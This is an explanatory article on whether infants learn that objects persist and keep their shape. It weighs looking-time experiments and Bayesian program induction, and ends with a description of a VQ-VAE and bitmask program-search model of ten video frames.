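# Program induction as a model of how infants and machines learn that objects persist and keep their shape

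## Infants' expectations about objects and the idea of learning by program search

Infants a few months old expect a toy hidden behind a cushion to still be there, and a block to keep its shape as it slides across a table. Developmental psychologists have long argued about where these expectations come from. One view is that infants start life with a specialised system for representing objects. Another is that a general-purpose learner could acquire the same expectations very early and from very little data through program induction, which means searching for short rules, written as computer programs, that describe what the learner sees.

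### Persistence, occlusion and rigidity

Persistence is the expectation that an object continues to exist, with its properties, through time and while hidden. Someone who shuts a red mug in a cupboard expects to find it there later, still red and no smaller. The psychologist Renée Baillargeon wrote in *Innate Ideas Revisited* (2008) that objects "persist, as they are, in time and space". The words "as they are" separate persistence from the narrower idea of object permanence, which covers only continued existence. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022) illustrates the difference with a plank that falls on an object and hides it. If the object could shrink out of sight, the plank might come to rest lower than it should even though the object still existed, which would violate persistence but not permanence.

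Occlusion occurs when one object hides all or part of another behind it, as when a parent steps behind a door. An observer cannot see the hidden part and so has to infer that it still exists.

Rigidity is the expectation that an object usually keeps its shape and size as it moves. A spoon does not lengthen on its way from the drawer to the table, although scarves fold and ice cubes melt. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, stated the principle precisely: "objects are interpreted as moving rigidly if such an interpretation exists". In this form, the principle also helps a viewer count objects. If two surfaces each move rigidly but in different ways, they look like two objects rather than one with a flexible middle, unless the viewer can see the middle.

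### A specialised system or a general learner

Jean Piaget concluded that young infants do not think of objects as adults do. In *Object permanence in five month old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) described the adult idea he had in mind. Adults believe that an object that exists at two separate moments must also have existed in between, and that an object that appears in two places must have travelled from one to the other. Experiments that measure how long infants look at events have since given many psychologists reason to think that infants share much of this idea within months of birth.

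The best-known explanation is the core-knowledge hypothesis, which holds that infants start with specialised systems for representing objects and a few other domains. In the 1990 paper, Spelke proposed four principles by which infants divide a scene into objects. Cohesion means that two points belong to the same object only if a connected surface links them. Boundedness means that they belong to different objects only if no connected surface links them. The other two principles are rigidity and "no action at a distance", which means that separated things move independently. Spelke wrote of "unlearned abilities" that later learning enriches but does not overturn.

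The argument for this position uses a puzzle from the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler. A child must be able to pick out objects before learning what they are like. The child's first way of picking out objects therefore has to come before learning, and it tends to perpetuate itself because it selects what the child goes on to learn about.

Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, widened the claim to six systems, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each is intermediate between perception and belief. It works from birth, automatically and without awareness, as perception does, but like belief it represents properties that nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an untouched object. Baillargeon, Stavans and colleagues (2012), in *Object Individuation and Physical Reasoning in Infancy*, make the closely related proposal that infants are born with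 a system for physical reasoning whose central principle is persistence. The researchers derive from this principle that objects cannot spontaneously appear or disappear, pass through one another, break apart, fuse, or change size, shape, pattern or colour.

Both versions are compatible with infants learning. Baillargeon and colleagues describe how infants come to understand occlusion before the age of two and a half months. Infants notice that the things they track sometimes disappear from view, and they find that this happens when one thing moves behind another. They explain this regularity by reasoning that the nearer thing must be hiding the farther one. This reasoning assumes that objects persist. An infant without that assumption could notice the same regularity but would have no grounds for concluding that the hidden thing still existed.

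The rival proposal is that infants learn that objects persist. An older tradition, from George Berkeley to Hermann von Helmholtz, also held that object perception comes from experience, but it supposed that infants begin by seeing only visible fragments and learn to go beyond them by acting on the world. Fränken, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling infant object perception as program induction*, suggest that the learning could be much faster. If a general learning mechanism reliably arrives at persistence and rigidity after a few examples, they argue, it could be that "infants simply induce these assumptions very early". Their learning system is domain-general, meaning that it was not designed for one subject such as objects, and earlier work had used it to model concept and language learning.

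Both sides accept that infants have these expectations and begin with some starting equipment, but they disagree over whether any of that equipment is about objects. On the core-knowledge side, Spelke (2024) leaves open how a newborn's first model of objects arises, though she suggests that spontaneous brain activity before birth may simulate the movements of solid bodies.

### Program induction in a number sequence

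A program is an explicit, executable rule that generates or transforms a description of something. For example, a learner that sees the sequence 2, 5, 8, 11 might have a programming language with three instructions. The first writes a given number, the second keeps adding a given number to the last one written, and the third writes numbers picked at random from 1 to 20. These basic operations are the learner's primitives, and every program it can consider is a combination of them. Program induction is learning by searching these programs for ones that explain the observations.

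Three quantities guide the search. The prior is the probability that the learner gives a program before seeing any data. Suppose that each instruction multiplies it by 1/100, so that longer programs start with lower priors. The likelihood is the probability of the observed numbers if the program is the true one. The posterior is the probability of the program after the data, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the other two multiplied together:

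P(program | data) ∝ P(program) × P(data | program)

| Program | Prior | Likelihood of 2, 5, 8, 11 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 2, then keep adding 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Write 2, write 5, write 8, write 11 | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| Write random numbers from 1 to 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 16 million |

If these were the only candidates, the adding rule would have a posterior above 99.9%. The random program is the simplest of the three, but it makes the data very improbable. The list reproduces the data perfectly but needs four instructions.

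A learner that looked only at likelihood could not choose between the rule and the list, even though only the rule gives a fifth number, 14. Likelihood alone is a worse guide when the data contain errors. Suppose that each number comes through correctly nine times in ten and otherwise turns into one of the other nineteen, and that the learner sees 2, 5, 9, 11. A list that copies these four numbers, including the error, now has a likelihood 171 times that of the adding rule. A learner that maximised likelihood would always pick the list, and so would memorise the data. The prior favours the rule by 10,000 to 1, so a Bayesian learner still prefers the rule, by about 58 to 1. A second error would reverse that preference, because enough contrary data can outweigh the prior.

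A learner needs some such preference however many examples it sees, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs that disagree about unseen cases (Chan and Cotterell, 2026, *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*). In a richer language, "add 3 until you reach 11, then repeat 11 for ever" would fit the original sequence as well as the simple rule does. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some generalisations over others, apart from its data. Here the bias lies in the primitives and the prior. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) attributes Bayesian models' ability to learn from few examples to the prior, which steers them towards reasonable generalisations. Priors are usually based on program length, but Chan and Cotterell take theirs from a large language model, which assigns higher probability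 to more plausible code.

The preference for short programs is a formal version of Occam's razor. Parab (2026), in *Towards a universal language of concepts*, a survey of program-based models of concepts, connects it with the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best explanation is the shortest program that accounts for the data. Taking logarithms shows the connection, because it turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum of two terms, one for the length of the program and one for whatever the program fails to predict. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026) use a weighted sum of this kind in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*. For example, a person can store the tune D, E, F, G as four notes or as "go up three steps from D". A single number in their model sets how much accuracy the learner will give up for a shorter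 program.

Working models follow the same scheme with larger sets of primitives. In *Logical word learning*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2021) simulated how children learn words for relatives. Their primitives include "parent", "child", "male" and "female", and the program for "grandpa" is *male(parent(parent(X)))*, where X is the speaker. A grammar lists the ways primitives can be combined and gives each a probability. A program's prior is the product of the probabilities of the steps that build it, so every extra step lowers the prior.

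### Three questions about the same expectation

People who argue about infants and objects often conflate three questions: whether a learner can acquire the expectation that objects persist and keep their shape from sparse data, whether infants do in fact learn it, and, if so, whether they learn it by searching programs. The evidence below comes from looking times, simulations, newborn chicks and neural networks. It has to be judged against each question separately, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

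Simulation can test whether abstract knowledge is learnable from sparse data. In *Learning a Theory of Causality*, Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) challenged the inference that abstract knowledge is innate because it appears early. They gave an ideal Bayesian learner observations from 50 causal systems of four variables each, along with 691 candidate theories of how causes work in general. In most runs, the learner settled on the correct theory after fewer than 30 observations per system, often before it had worked out the individual systems. Abstract knowledge can therefore be learned from data even when it appears before specific knowledge. But the simulation shows this only for a learner that has the correct theory among its candidates from the start and receives a cue that perfectly marks outside interventions.

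How much data counts as sparse depends on the prior. Chan and Cotterell state that if a program with prior *p* matches the target on *N* randomly drawn examples, its error rate on new cases is at most (ln(1/*p*) + ln(1/δ))/*N*, where δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With δ at 5%, the bound guarantees an error rate of about 10% or less after 122 examples for a program with a prior of 1 in 10,000, and after 214 for one with a prior of 1 in 100 million. A modeller can make almost any expectation learnable from few examples by choosing primitives that express it briefly. Parab treats the division between primitive and learned concepts as an open problem.

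Experiments on infants and other young animals can test whether infants learn the expectation, but the age at which it appears is weak evidence. A four-month-old has already had four months to watch things move, and an ability can appear late without being learned, as the psychologist Eleanor Gibson's work on depth perception shows. Gibson placed animals on a platform between a shallow step and an apparent drop, with glass making both sides equally safe. Rats reared in darkness avoided the drop the first time they saw it. Cats reared in darkness walked on both sides at first and came to avoid the drop over the following days, as their vision adjusted to the light, even though everything they had experienced on the glass implied that it was safe. Researchers can get stronger evidence by controlling or adding to what a young animal sees and checking whether its expectations change.

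The question about program search is harder, because many kinds of learner could reach the same expectation from the same data. Mollica and Piantadosi say that their grammar defines the space of possible hypotheses and is not necessarily a model of how people search it. Support for the search has to come from signs of it in behaviour. Zhou and colleagues looked for such signs in an online experiment in which people learned melodies note by note and then recalled them. Recall errors tended towards simpler tunes, and people responded more slowly where the model placed a boundary between one subprogram and the next. These participants could reproduce a melody and choose how to continue it, but a four-month-old watching a ball roll behind a screen can't respond in these ways. Most of what psychologists know about infants' expectations comes from how long they look.

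## What looking-time experiments show about persistence, occlusion and rigidity

Psychologists use two main methods to work out what infants expect from how long they look.

### How looking becomes evidence

In one method, habituation, an infant sits facing a small stage while experimenters show the same display repeatedly, ending each trial when the infant looks away for two seconds. Looks usually get shorter. Under a common rule, the repetitions stop once looking time over three trials in a row falls to half the total for the first three. For example, if an infant's first three looks last 40, 30 and 20 seconds, 90 in all, the repetitions stop when three looks in a row total 45 seconds or less. The experimenters then alternate two new displays. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, explain that infants look longest at new displays that adults judge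 most different from the old one. The display an infant looks at longer is therefore the one that seems less like what the infant has already seen.

The other method is violation of expectation, in which infants see one event that fits an expectation and one that breaks it. If infants reliably look longer at the second event, given suitable controls, Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009), in *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, take this as evidence that the infants hold the expectation and notice the breach. Researchers often call this response "surprise", but they mean heightened attention, with or without a startled expression.

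Many experiments combine the two methods, which makes looking times harder to interpret. Habituation makes infants look longer at new things, and an impossible event may also be more or less novel than the possible event it is compared with. In a good design, novelty and impossibility predict opposite results.

### Persistence: a box behind a moving screen

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman tested 21 infants, aged about five and a half months, using a wooden screen hinged to the floor like a drawbridge. The infants first watched the screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees with nothing behind it. The experimenters then stood a yellow box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung the full 180 degrees, through the space the box occupied, then swung back to reveal the box intact.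 The experimenters created this illusion with two identical stages and a one-way mirror, switching the lights so that infants saw the screen fall on the stage without a box.

An infant who forgot about the box should look longer at the possible event, because only that event showed a new, shorter swing. The infants instead looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials. In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood to one side of the screen's path. These infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials.

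Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, ran the experiment with younger infants. The new control condition had no box, because infants in the earlier one might have been staring at the box and ignoring the screen. The average looking times, in seconds, were as follows.

| Infants | Toy in the path, full swing | Toy in the path, short swing | Empty path, full swing | Empty path, short swing |
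|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months | 29.2 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ months, fast habituators | 23.8 | 14.7 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| 3½ months, slow habituators | 23.5 | 27.7 | 20.3 | 18.3 |
| 3½ months, repeat study, fast habituators | 22.0 | 14.2 | not run | not run |
| 3½ months, repeat study, slow habituators | 23.2 | 26.4 | not run | not run |

The result at four and a half months is clear, though it comes from 12 infants in each condition. At three and a half months, the group as a whole showed no reliable difference. A difference appeared only when Baillargeon separated the infants who had habituated within six or seven trials from those who took longer or never reached the criterion. Splitting the group after looking at the data would normally be a reason for doubt, but the same pattern appeared in a new group of 24 infants, who saw a Mr. Potato Head instead of the box. The finding still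 applies to only about half the infants tested at that age (9 of the 20 who saw the box and 12 of the 24 who saw the toy). Later citations tend to omit this qualification. *Investigating the social environment of the A-not-B search task*, for example, reports the result as applying to infants as young as three and a half months.

Other displays use the same logic without the swinging screen. *Conditions for Young Infants' Perception of Object Trajectories* (Bremner, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1986 experiment by Baillargeon in which a toy truck ran down a track, passed behind a screen and came out the other side. The experimenter then lifted the screen to show a block standing either on the track or behind it, lowered the screen and ran the truck again. Infants of six and eight months looked longer when the block had been on the track. The truck moved the same way in both events,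 so a preference for one kind of movement cannot explain the difference.

Baillargeon and Julie DeVos published work with younger infants in 1991, including a version of the same event with a toy car. Macmillan's *Testing Object Permanence in Babies* illustrates another of their displays, where a carrot passes behind a panel with a window. A short carrot can pass below the window unseen, but a tall one should be visible through it. Infants of three and a half months looked longer when the tall carrot did not appear in the window. They had apparently kept track of the carrot's height as well as its existence, which is closer to persistence in the full sense.

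### Occlusion: a rod with its middle hidden

The experiment with a partly hidden rod instead tests what infants think is behind an obstacle. Kellman and Spelke showed 16 infants of about four months a black rod sliding from side to side behind a block that covered its middle. After habituation, they removed the block and alternated a complete rod with a broken one that had a gap where the block had been. The broken rod should look new if the infants had perceived a single rod, and the complete rod should look new if they had perceived two short pieces.

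Infants looked at the complete rod 0.6 seconds longer than in their last look before the change, and at the broken rod 32.2 seconds longer. Another 16 infants, who had watched a display in which only the top piece moved, looked about eight seconds longer at each rod. The effect came mostly from the first pair of trials. For half the infants in the main group, the original rod was two pieces with a hidden gap, so they inferred from its motion that it was one rod.

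When the rod was stationary, infants looked about equally at the complete and broken rods, even though the visible ends were the same colour and lined up exactly. Adults readily see one rod in this display. Kellman and Spelke also tested the infants with two pieces so short that previously visible parts of the rod were missing. The infants noticed, so they had not ignored the rod or seen it end at the block's edge. Kellman and Spelke conclude that infants see a stationary rod as continuing behind the block, but in no definite way, much as adults have no definite impression of what lies behind their heads.

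Spelke (1990) reports follow-up experiments in which vertical movement and movement towards or away from the infant worked as well as sideways movement, and in which giving the rod's ends different colours and textures did not weaken the effect. In one experiment, the infant's chair moved. Infants saw a connected rod when it moved with the chair, even though its image hardly shifted on the retina, but not when it stood still and its image slid across the retina. The effect therefore depends on movement in the room, which a visual system has to work out, rather than movement on the retina. Anyone who models these experiments with a learner that is given positions in space is assuming that this work has already been done.

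Results with newborns are mixed. In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues reported that newborns who had watched a moving, partly hidden rod then looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces. Four-month-olds show the opposite preference. In 2006 Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found the four-month pattern in newborns when the rod jumped between positions instead of sliding. Bremner and colleagues, summarizing later work, report that two-month-olds see a connected object only if the block in front of it is narrow.

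### Objects that pass out of sight

When an object disappears completely behind a screen, infants have to connect what went in with what came out. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed four-month-olds two screens with a gap between them. In one version, an object passed behind the first screen, crossed the gap and passed behind the second. In the other, nothing crossed the gap, but an object emerged at the far side. Infants who had watched the first version later looked longer at two objects than at one, while those who had watched the second looked longer at one than at two. They seem to have counted one object when the path was connected and two when it was not. The evidence for the second result is firmer, because in a repeat with a baseline group, which Spelke describes in the 1990 paper, only infants who had watched the disconnected version differed from baseline.

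Whether four-month-olds see a moving ball's path as continuous behind a single screen depends on the details of the display. Scott Johnson, Gavin Bremner and colleagues habituated infants to a ball that rolled back and forth behind a screen, then removed the screen and alternated a complete path with one that had a gap in the middle. Longer looking at the path with the gap implies that infants had seen the original path as continuous. Two-month-olds showed no sign of this at any screen width, while six-month-olds saw a continuous path even behind a wide screen. Four-month-olds fell in between, and Bremner and colleagues ran five more experiments with 140 infants of that age to separate the effect of how long the ball was hidden from the effect of how far it travelled while hidden.

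| Screen width | Ball fully hidden for | Ball's size and speed | What four-month-olds seem to have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 cm | 0.07 s | small, steady | a continuous path |
| 7.0 cm | 0.70 s | small, slows while hidden | a continuous path |
| 12.1 cm | 0.40 s | small, steady | a continuous path |
| 14.8 cm | 0.33 s | small, steady and fast | unclear |
| 14.8 cm | 0.77 s | small, steady and slow | unclear |
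| 14.8 cm | 0.23 s | small, speeds up while hidden | a continuous path |
| 14.8 cm | 0.70 s | small, slows while hidden | unclear |
| 17.7 cm | 0.67 s | small, steady | a broken path |
| 17.7 cm | 0.07 s | large, steady | a continuous path |
| 17.7 cm | 0.20 s | small, speeds up while hidden | a continuous path |

Four-month-olds perceive a ball's path as continuous behind a screen if the ball is out of sight for either a short enough time or a short enough distance. They do not seem to react when the ball changes speed behind the screen. *Infants' use of speed information to individuate objects in occlusion events* (Wilcox and Schweinle, 2003) reported a reaction to wrong timing at three and a half months, but Bremner and colleagues think this result probably depends on the extreme case in which the object reappears at once.

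Whether young infants see a continuous path also depends on the ball's direction and where it disappears. In *Limits of Object Persistence*, Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2017) found that four-month-olds saw continuous paths when the ball moved horizontally or vertically, but not when it moved at 45 degrees. Six- and eight-month-olds saw the diagonal path as continuous too. In *Perception of occlusion by young infants*, Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2016) report that four-month-olds treated the path as broken when the ball vanished 2.5 cm before it reached the screen or 2.5 cm after it had passed the edge.

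These results seem hard to reconcile with those from the rotating screen, which hid the box for about eight seconds in every ten. Infants of about the same age could fail when a ball disappeared for two thirds of a second. The tasks differ, since the box stays in place and the ball has to be followed along a hidden path. But a model that gives a four-month-old only the rule "objects persist" would not predict the results in the table above. It would also need some account of noise, memory or attention.

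Bremner and colleagues conclude that infants' grasp of persistence begins at around four months as a limited perceptual ability and only later supports a general concept. They argue that if infants already held the general principle, the world would constantly seem to violate it. A defender of core knowledge can answer that the principle applies only when the visual system registers one thing passing behind another, which it often fails to do at four months. This answer is coherent, but testing it requires an independent sign of when the visual system has failed. Eye movements might provide one, since Bremner and colleagues attribute infants' difficulty with diagonal paths to immature control of the eyes.

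### Rigidity: one object or two

The evidence on rigidity comes mainly from displays of two objects that touch. In 1987, Roberta Kestenbaum, Nancy Termine and Spelke tested three-month-olds with pairs of objects that differed in colour, texture and shape and had misaligned edges. Infants responded to the objects as a single unit when they stood still and touched, but as two when a gap separated them, even a gap in depth. Adults who saw the same displays also used colour and shape to tell the objects apart.

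In 1989 Spelke, Claes von Hofsten and Kestenbaum added motion and watched where infants reached, assuming that infants reach for whatever they take to be a whole. Infants treated two objects as separate when one moved against the other, even if they stayed in contact, and as a single object when they moved together. According to *Gestalt relations and object perception*, looking and reaching gave the same results across these studies at three and five months. This agreement is useful because reaching does not share the problems of interpreting a long look.

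The stacked blocks are less clear evidence of rigidity. Spelke's principle of cohesion, that all parts of an object stay connected, already separates two touching blocks when one slides over the other, because neighbouring points on their surfaces move apart. Rigidity adds something to cohesion only when the infant cannot inspect the join. Arlette Streri and Spelke (1988) tested this case by touch. Four-month-olds held a ring in each hand under a cloth, without feeling the space between them. For some infants the rings moved only as a fixed pair, and for others they moved independently. The infants then saw connected and separated rings. Those who had felt the fixed pair looked longer at separated rings, and those who had felt independent movement looked longer at connected ones. The independently moving rings could have been joined by a soft link, but infants seem not to have assumed one.

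All these experiments test how infants use motion to divide up a scene. None of them tests whether infants are surprised when an object changes shape. The ball-and-screen experiments come closer, and their results count against the view that four-month-olds strictly expect objects to keep their shape. In a 2013 study that the 2017 paper summarises, infants still saw one continuous path when the object changed shape behind the screen. A change of colour left them undecided, and they saw the path as broken only when both shape and colour changed.

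Older infants make more use of such features. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object individuation in young infants*, found that seven-and-a-half-month-olds looked longer when a ball went behind a screen and a box came out, provided the screen was too narrow to hide both at once. They also cite evidence that infants use features to divide up some stationary displays by four and a half months, so the failures with stacked objects may not occur with every display. Rigidity therefore has weaker support than persistence at these ages. Charles Kemp and Fei Xu's later model reproduces the stacked-block result, but reproducing that result is not enough to show that a learner matches a general belief about shape.

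### Reaching for hidden things

Piaget's main evidence was that infants younger than about nine months do not lift a cloth to get a toy they have just seen disappear under it. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman argue that these infants fail because lifting a cloth to grasp a toy means performing one action for the sake of another, which infants start doing at about the same age. Five-month-olds will reach for an object after the lights go out, when nothing has to be moved first, which gives this explanation some support. But Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman point out that Piaget's theory could explain such a reach as the continuation of a movement the infant began before the lights went out. Baillargeon also concedes a difficulty for their explanation, since three- and four-month-olds will pull a chain to shake a toy at the other end, which looks like one action for the sake of another.

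The gap remains at nine months. Infants of that age who have found a toy in one place often search there again after watching someone hide it in another, although eight-month-olds look longer when a hand retrieves a toy from the wrong place. Children aged two and a half still search at chance for a hidden ball when its path and a visible barrier indicate where it stopped. They can coordinate two actions at that age, so clumsiness does not explain their failure.

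Looking and searching seem to follow different rules. Spelke and colleagues note that early search works best when an object moves smoothly and reappears where its path would take it, and often fails when the object changes speed or goes somewhere new. In their looking experiments, four-month-olds used the connectedness of a path and ignored its smoothness. So whatever looking experiments measure, infants cannot yet use it for every purpose.

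### Surprise, novelty or familiarity

The most persistent objection to the rotating-screen experiment is that the impossible event, the full swing, was also the movement infants had already been watching. Infants who have not finished taking in a display sometimes prefer to keep looking at it, so their longer looking at the full swing might reflect familiarity and have nothing to do with the box.

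Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) tested whether infants look longer at an event because it is impossible in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*. They habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a screen making a full swing with no block, a short swing that stopped at the block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through it. Every infant then saw all three events and a short swing with no block. If impossibility drives looking, infants should look longer at the swing through the block whichever event they saw first. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that looking depended instead on how novel or familiar the events were.

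Baillargeon's earlier data contain two problems for the simplest version of this account. Infants in the empty-path control had watched the same full swing and did not prefer it. And a preference for the familiar should be strongest in infants who have not finished habituating, but the fast habituators looked longer at the full swing, while the slow ones leaned slightly the other way. A critic could reply that infants start taking in the scene afresh when the box is introduced, which would explain the control result but not very well the difference between fast and slow habituators. The critic could also point to an order effect. Across both conditions at four and a half months, infants who saw the full swing first looked at it for 24.2 seconds and at the short swing for 14.5, while those who saw the short swing first looked at each for about 20. Baillargeon calls such effects common in infant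 research and of little theoretical interest, but they deserve more attention when the groups have only 12 infants.

The objection is weaker against the rod and rolling-ball experiments, which are designed to measure infants' response to novelty. Infants might instead prefer the familiar display, which would reverse every conclusion. Bremner and colleagues answer that this rarely happens once infants have met a standard habituation criterion, and that if it did, the orderly change with age would be very hard to explain.

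Infants might also learn the relevant expectation during the experiment. Baillargeon raised a form of this possibility in a footnote, suggesting that habituation might teach infants that the screen turns freely through empty space. *Preexisting Knowledge Versus On-Line Learning* (2005) describes a test that familiarises some infants with everyday events and others with anomalous ones. Five-month-olds who had first watched everyday events with objects buried in sand reacted to anomalous ones, but both prior knowledge and learning during the experiment predict this. Infants who see the anomalous events first are the ones who can help distinguish the two explanations. The possibility is especially important if infants can learn from a few examples, because a habituation phase provides them.

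Other measures have not fully resolved doubts about the classic results. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, compared six-month-olds' responses to a new object and to an object that someone had secretly swapped. Total looking time rose in both cases and did not distinguish them, but infants looked towards other people more often after the swap. This gives some support to the idea that infants have expectations, but casts doubt on total looking time as the usual way of measuring them.

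*Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (2020) reports a simpler test, chosen partly to avoid the rotating screen's confounds. A screen opened to reveal an object or an empty space, and the researchers measured infants' pupils, which can widen when something is unexpected. The same empty space could be expected or unexpected, depending on what had been there before. Pupil responses showed that 18-month-olds had kept the hidden object in mind, but there was no such evidence for 10-month-olds. This null result does not cancel the positive results from looking times, but looking times are supposed to show the same ability well before ten months.

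In 2024, *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* cited a recent meta-analysis of the looking-time literature but still described the processes behind longer looking as "hotly debated". Proposed explanations include specific expectations about objects and simpler responses to what is on display. Even researchers who accept that infants have these expectations have not settled whether a long look reflects only surprise or also a wish to find out more.

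The case for persistence should rest on several displays with different weaknesses, such as the truck, the carrots and the two screens, rather than on the rotating screen alone. Together they make it likely that infants under six months keep some record of hidden objects. They give much less reason to think that this record is as general or as reliable as adults' belief that objects persist.

### What age of onset can settle

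Piaget thought that infants come to believe in lasting objects by coordinating their actions, which they start to do at around nine months. If infants already keep track of a hidden box at three and a half months, they cannot have learned to do so this way. As Baillargeon wrote in 1987, no explanation can depend on perceptual or motor abilities more advanced than those available after the third month.

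Learning is still possible under this restriction. Baillargeon wrote that the notion of a lasting object may be innate, or that infants may be born with "a learning mechanism that is capable of arriving at this notion" from a limited set of observations. Infants could collect such observations by watching objects move, or by noticing that their own hands sometimes cover things and sometimes disappear behind them. Baillargeon did not think the experiments could show which possibility was right, and left open whether the mechanism would be restricted in what it could notice or conclude.

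The pattern of ages at which infants succeed on different tasks is more informative than the earliest age of success. The ability to see a stationary, partly hidden shape as a single thing develops gradually. Five-month-olds fail even when the visible parts match in colour and line up. Seven-month-olds succeed with those, but do not yet see mismatched parts as separate things, which children can do by two and a half years. Spelke takes the lack of a single starting age as a sign that children learn these cues one at a time. Similarly, Theuer, Koch and colleagues (2024) note in *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* that three-and-a-half-month-olds take an object's height into account when it goes behind something but not yet when it goes inside something. An inborn principle that objects keep their height would not, on its own, produce that delay.

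Infants get better at following a ball behind a screen between two and six months, but this doesn't prove that they are learning about objects. Their eye movements also mature during this period, and both changes could occur at the usual ages in an infant who learned nothing about objects. Whether a learner could acquire the idea of a lasting object from sparse data is a separate question, which can be studied without infants.

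## How a program-search model turns ten video frames into a rule

Fränken and colleagues built a computer model that receives ten frames of a simple animation and searches for a short program that predicts each frame from the one before. They call the model idealised, which usually means it shows what a capable learner could conclude from the data, without imitating the limits of a real learner's memory or attention.

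The model works in four steps. It first uses a neural network to turn each frame into a grid of code numbers. It then makes a separate grid of ones and zeros, called a bitmask, for each code. Next, it searches for programs that explain how the bitmasks change over time. Finally, it uses the best programs to fill in whatever it could not observe, and looks for further patterns in whatever they leave unexplained. The last two steps repeat until the result stops changing or time runs out.

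### From frames to bitmasks

A video frame contains thousands of coloured dots, so a program that predicted every dot would be very long. Fränken and colleagues therefore compress each frame with a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a neural network introduced in van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu's *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). An autoencoder turns an image into a compact description and then rebuilds an approximation of the image from it. In a VQ-VAE, the description consists of entries from a fixed list called the codebook.

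The network has three parts. An encoder turns each small region of the image into a list of numbers. A look-up step compares this list with every entry in the codebook and keeps only the index of the nearest one. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the chosen entries. Suppose the codebook contains the entries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2) for some region. The nearest entry is the second one, (1, 0), so the region gets code 2.

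Training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder to reduce a loss with three terms:

loss = reconstruction error + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

Here z is the encoder's output, e is the nearest codebook entry, and sg[ ] marks a quantity that training holds fixed in that term. The first term falls as the rebuilt image gets closer to the original. The second moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output. The third keeps the encoder's output close to the entry, with a weight β that van den Oord and colleagues set to 0.25. A small change in z usually leaves the chosen entry, and therefore the reconstruction error, the same, so training can't use that error directly to improve the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore pass the decoder's correction signal straight back to the encoder, as if the look-up were not there.

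In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues used a VQ-VAE with a codebook of 512 entries to reduce colour images of 128 by 128 pixels to grids of 32 by 32 codes. The codes took up about 43 times fewer bits, and the rebuilt images looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. They argue that such codes capture features that spread over many pixels, as objects do, and leave out local noise. When they trained a VQ-VAE on speech, the rebuilt recordings kept the words but changed the intonation. Developers have since widely adopted the method for speech and for models that combine text with images, according to *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026).

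Fränken and colleagues chose this network because it has no built-in assumptions about what an object is. It learns whatever codes help it rebuild images. They trained it before the program search began and name this separate training as a limitation. The ten frames are the data for the program search only. The encoder had its own training images, and Fränken and colleagues do not report how many.

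The model makes a bitmask for each code that occurs, which is a grid with a one wherever that code appears and a zero everywhere else. If a row of codes is 6, 6, 4, 4, 6, that row of the bitmask for code 4 is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. In a draft description of the model, Fränken and colleagues use code 4 for a large object and code 6 for the background, and obtain one bitmask for each object.

This match between codes and objects depends on the scene. Two identical balls would share a code and therefore a bitmask, while a striped ball might need several. Movement can also disrupt the match, because the bitmasks track an object only if the encoder gives it the same codes wherever it goes. In the 128-pixel example above, each code stands for a region about four pixels wide, so an object that moved two pixels would sit differently across the regions and might get new codes.

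### A language for changing bitmasks

A program in this model takes a bitmask and returns another as the prediction for the next frame. Fränken and colleagues supply three groups of primitives.

| Group | Primitives | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Number functions | add, subtract, multiply, divide, modulus, negate, constant | Calculate a number, such as how far to move |
| Set functions | union, intersection | Combine two bitmasks, keeping the cells that are on in either (union) or in both (intersection) |
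| Bitmask functions | move along x, move along y, complement, constant | Shift a bitmask, swap its ones and zeros, or leave it unchanged |

The program for an object that moves steadily to the right is (λ (move x 1)). The λ marks a function that takes a bitmask as input, and (move x 1) shifts that bitmask one cell along the horizontal axis. An object that stays put has a shorter program, (λ (const)), which returns the bitmask unchanged.

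Longer programs nest one operation inside another. Fränken and colleagues describe a melting block with (λ (intersection (move y (neg n)) (const))). This program moves a copy of the block down by n cells and keeps only the cells where the copy overlaps the original. The block loses its top n rows, and its bottom stays where it is.

The number functions can use the frame number, from 1 to 10. In the draft's example, a function divides the frame number by 2, takes the remainder and adds 3, which produces 4, 3, 4, 3 and so on. If a program used these values as the distance to move, the object would alternate between longer and shorter steps.

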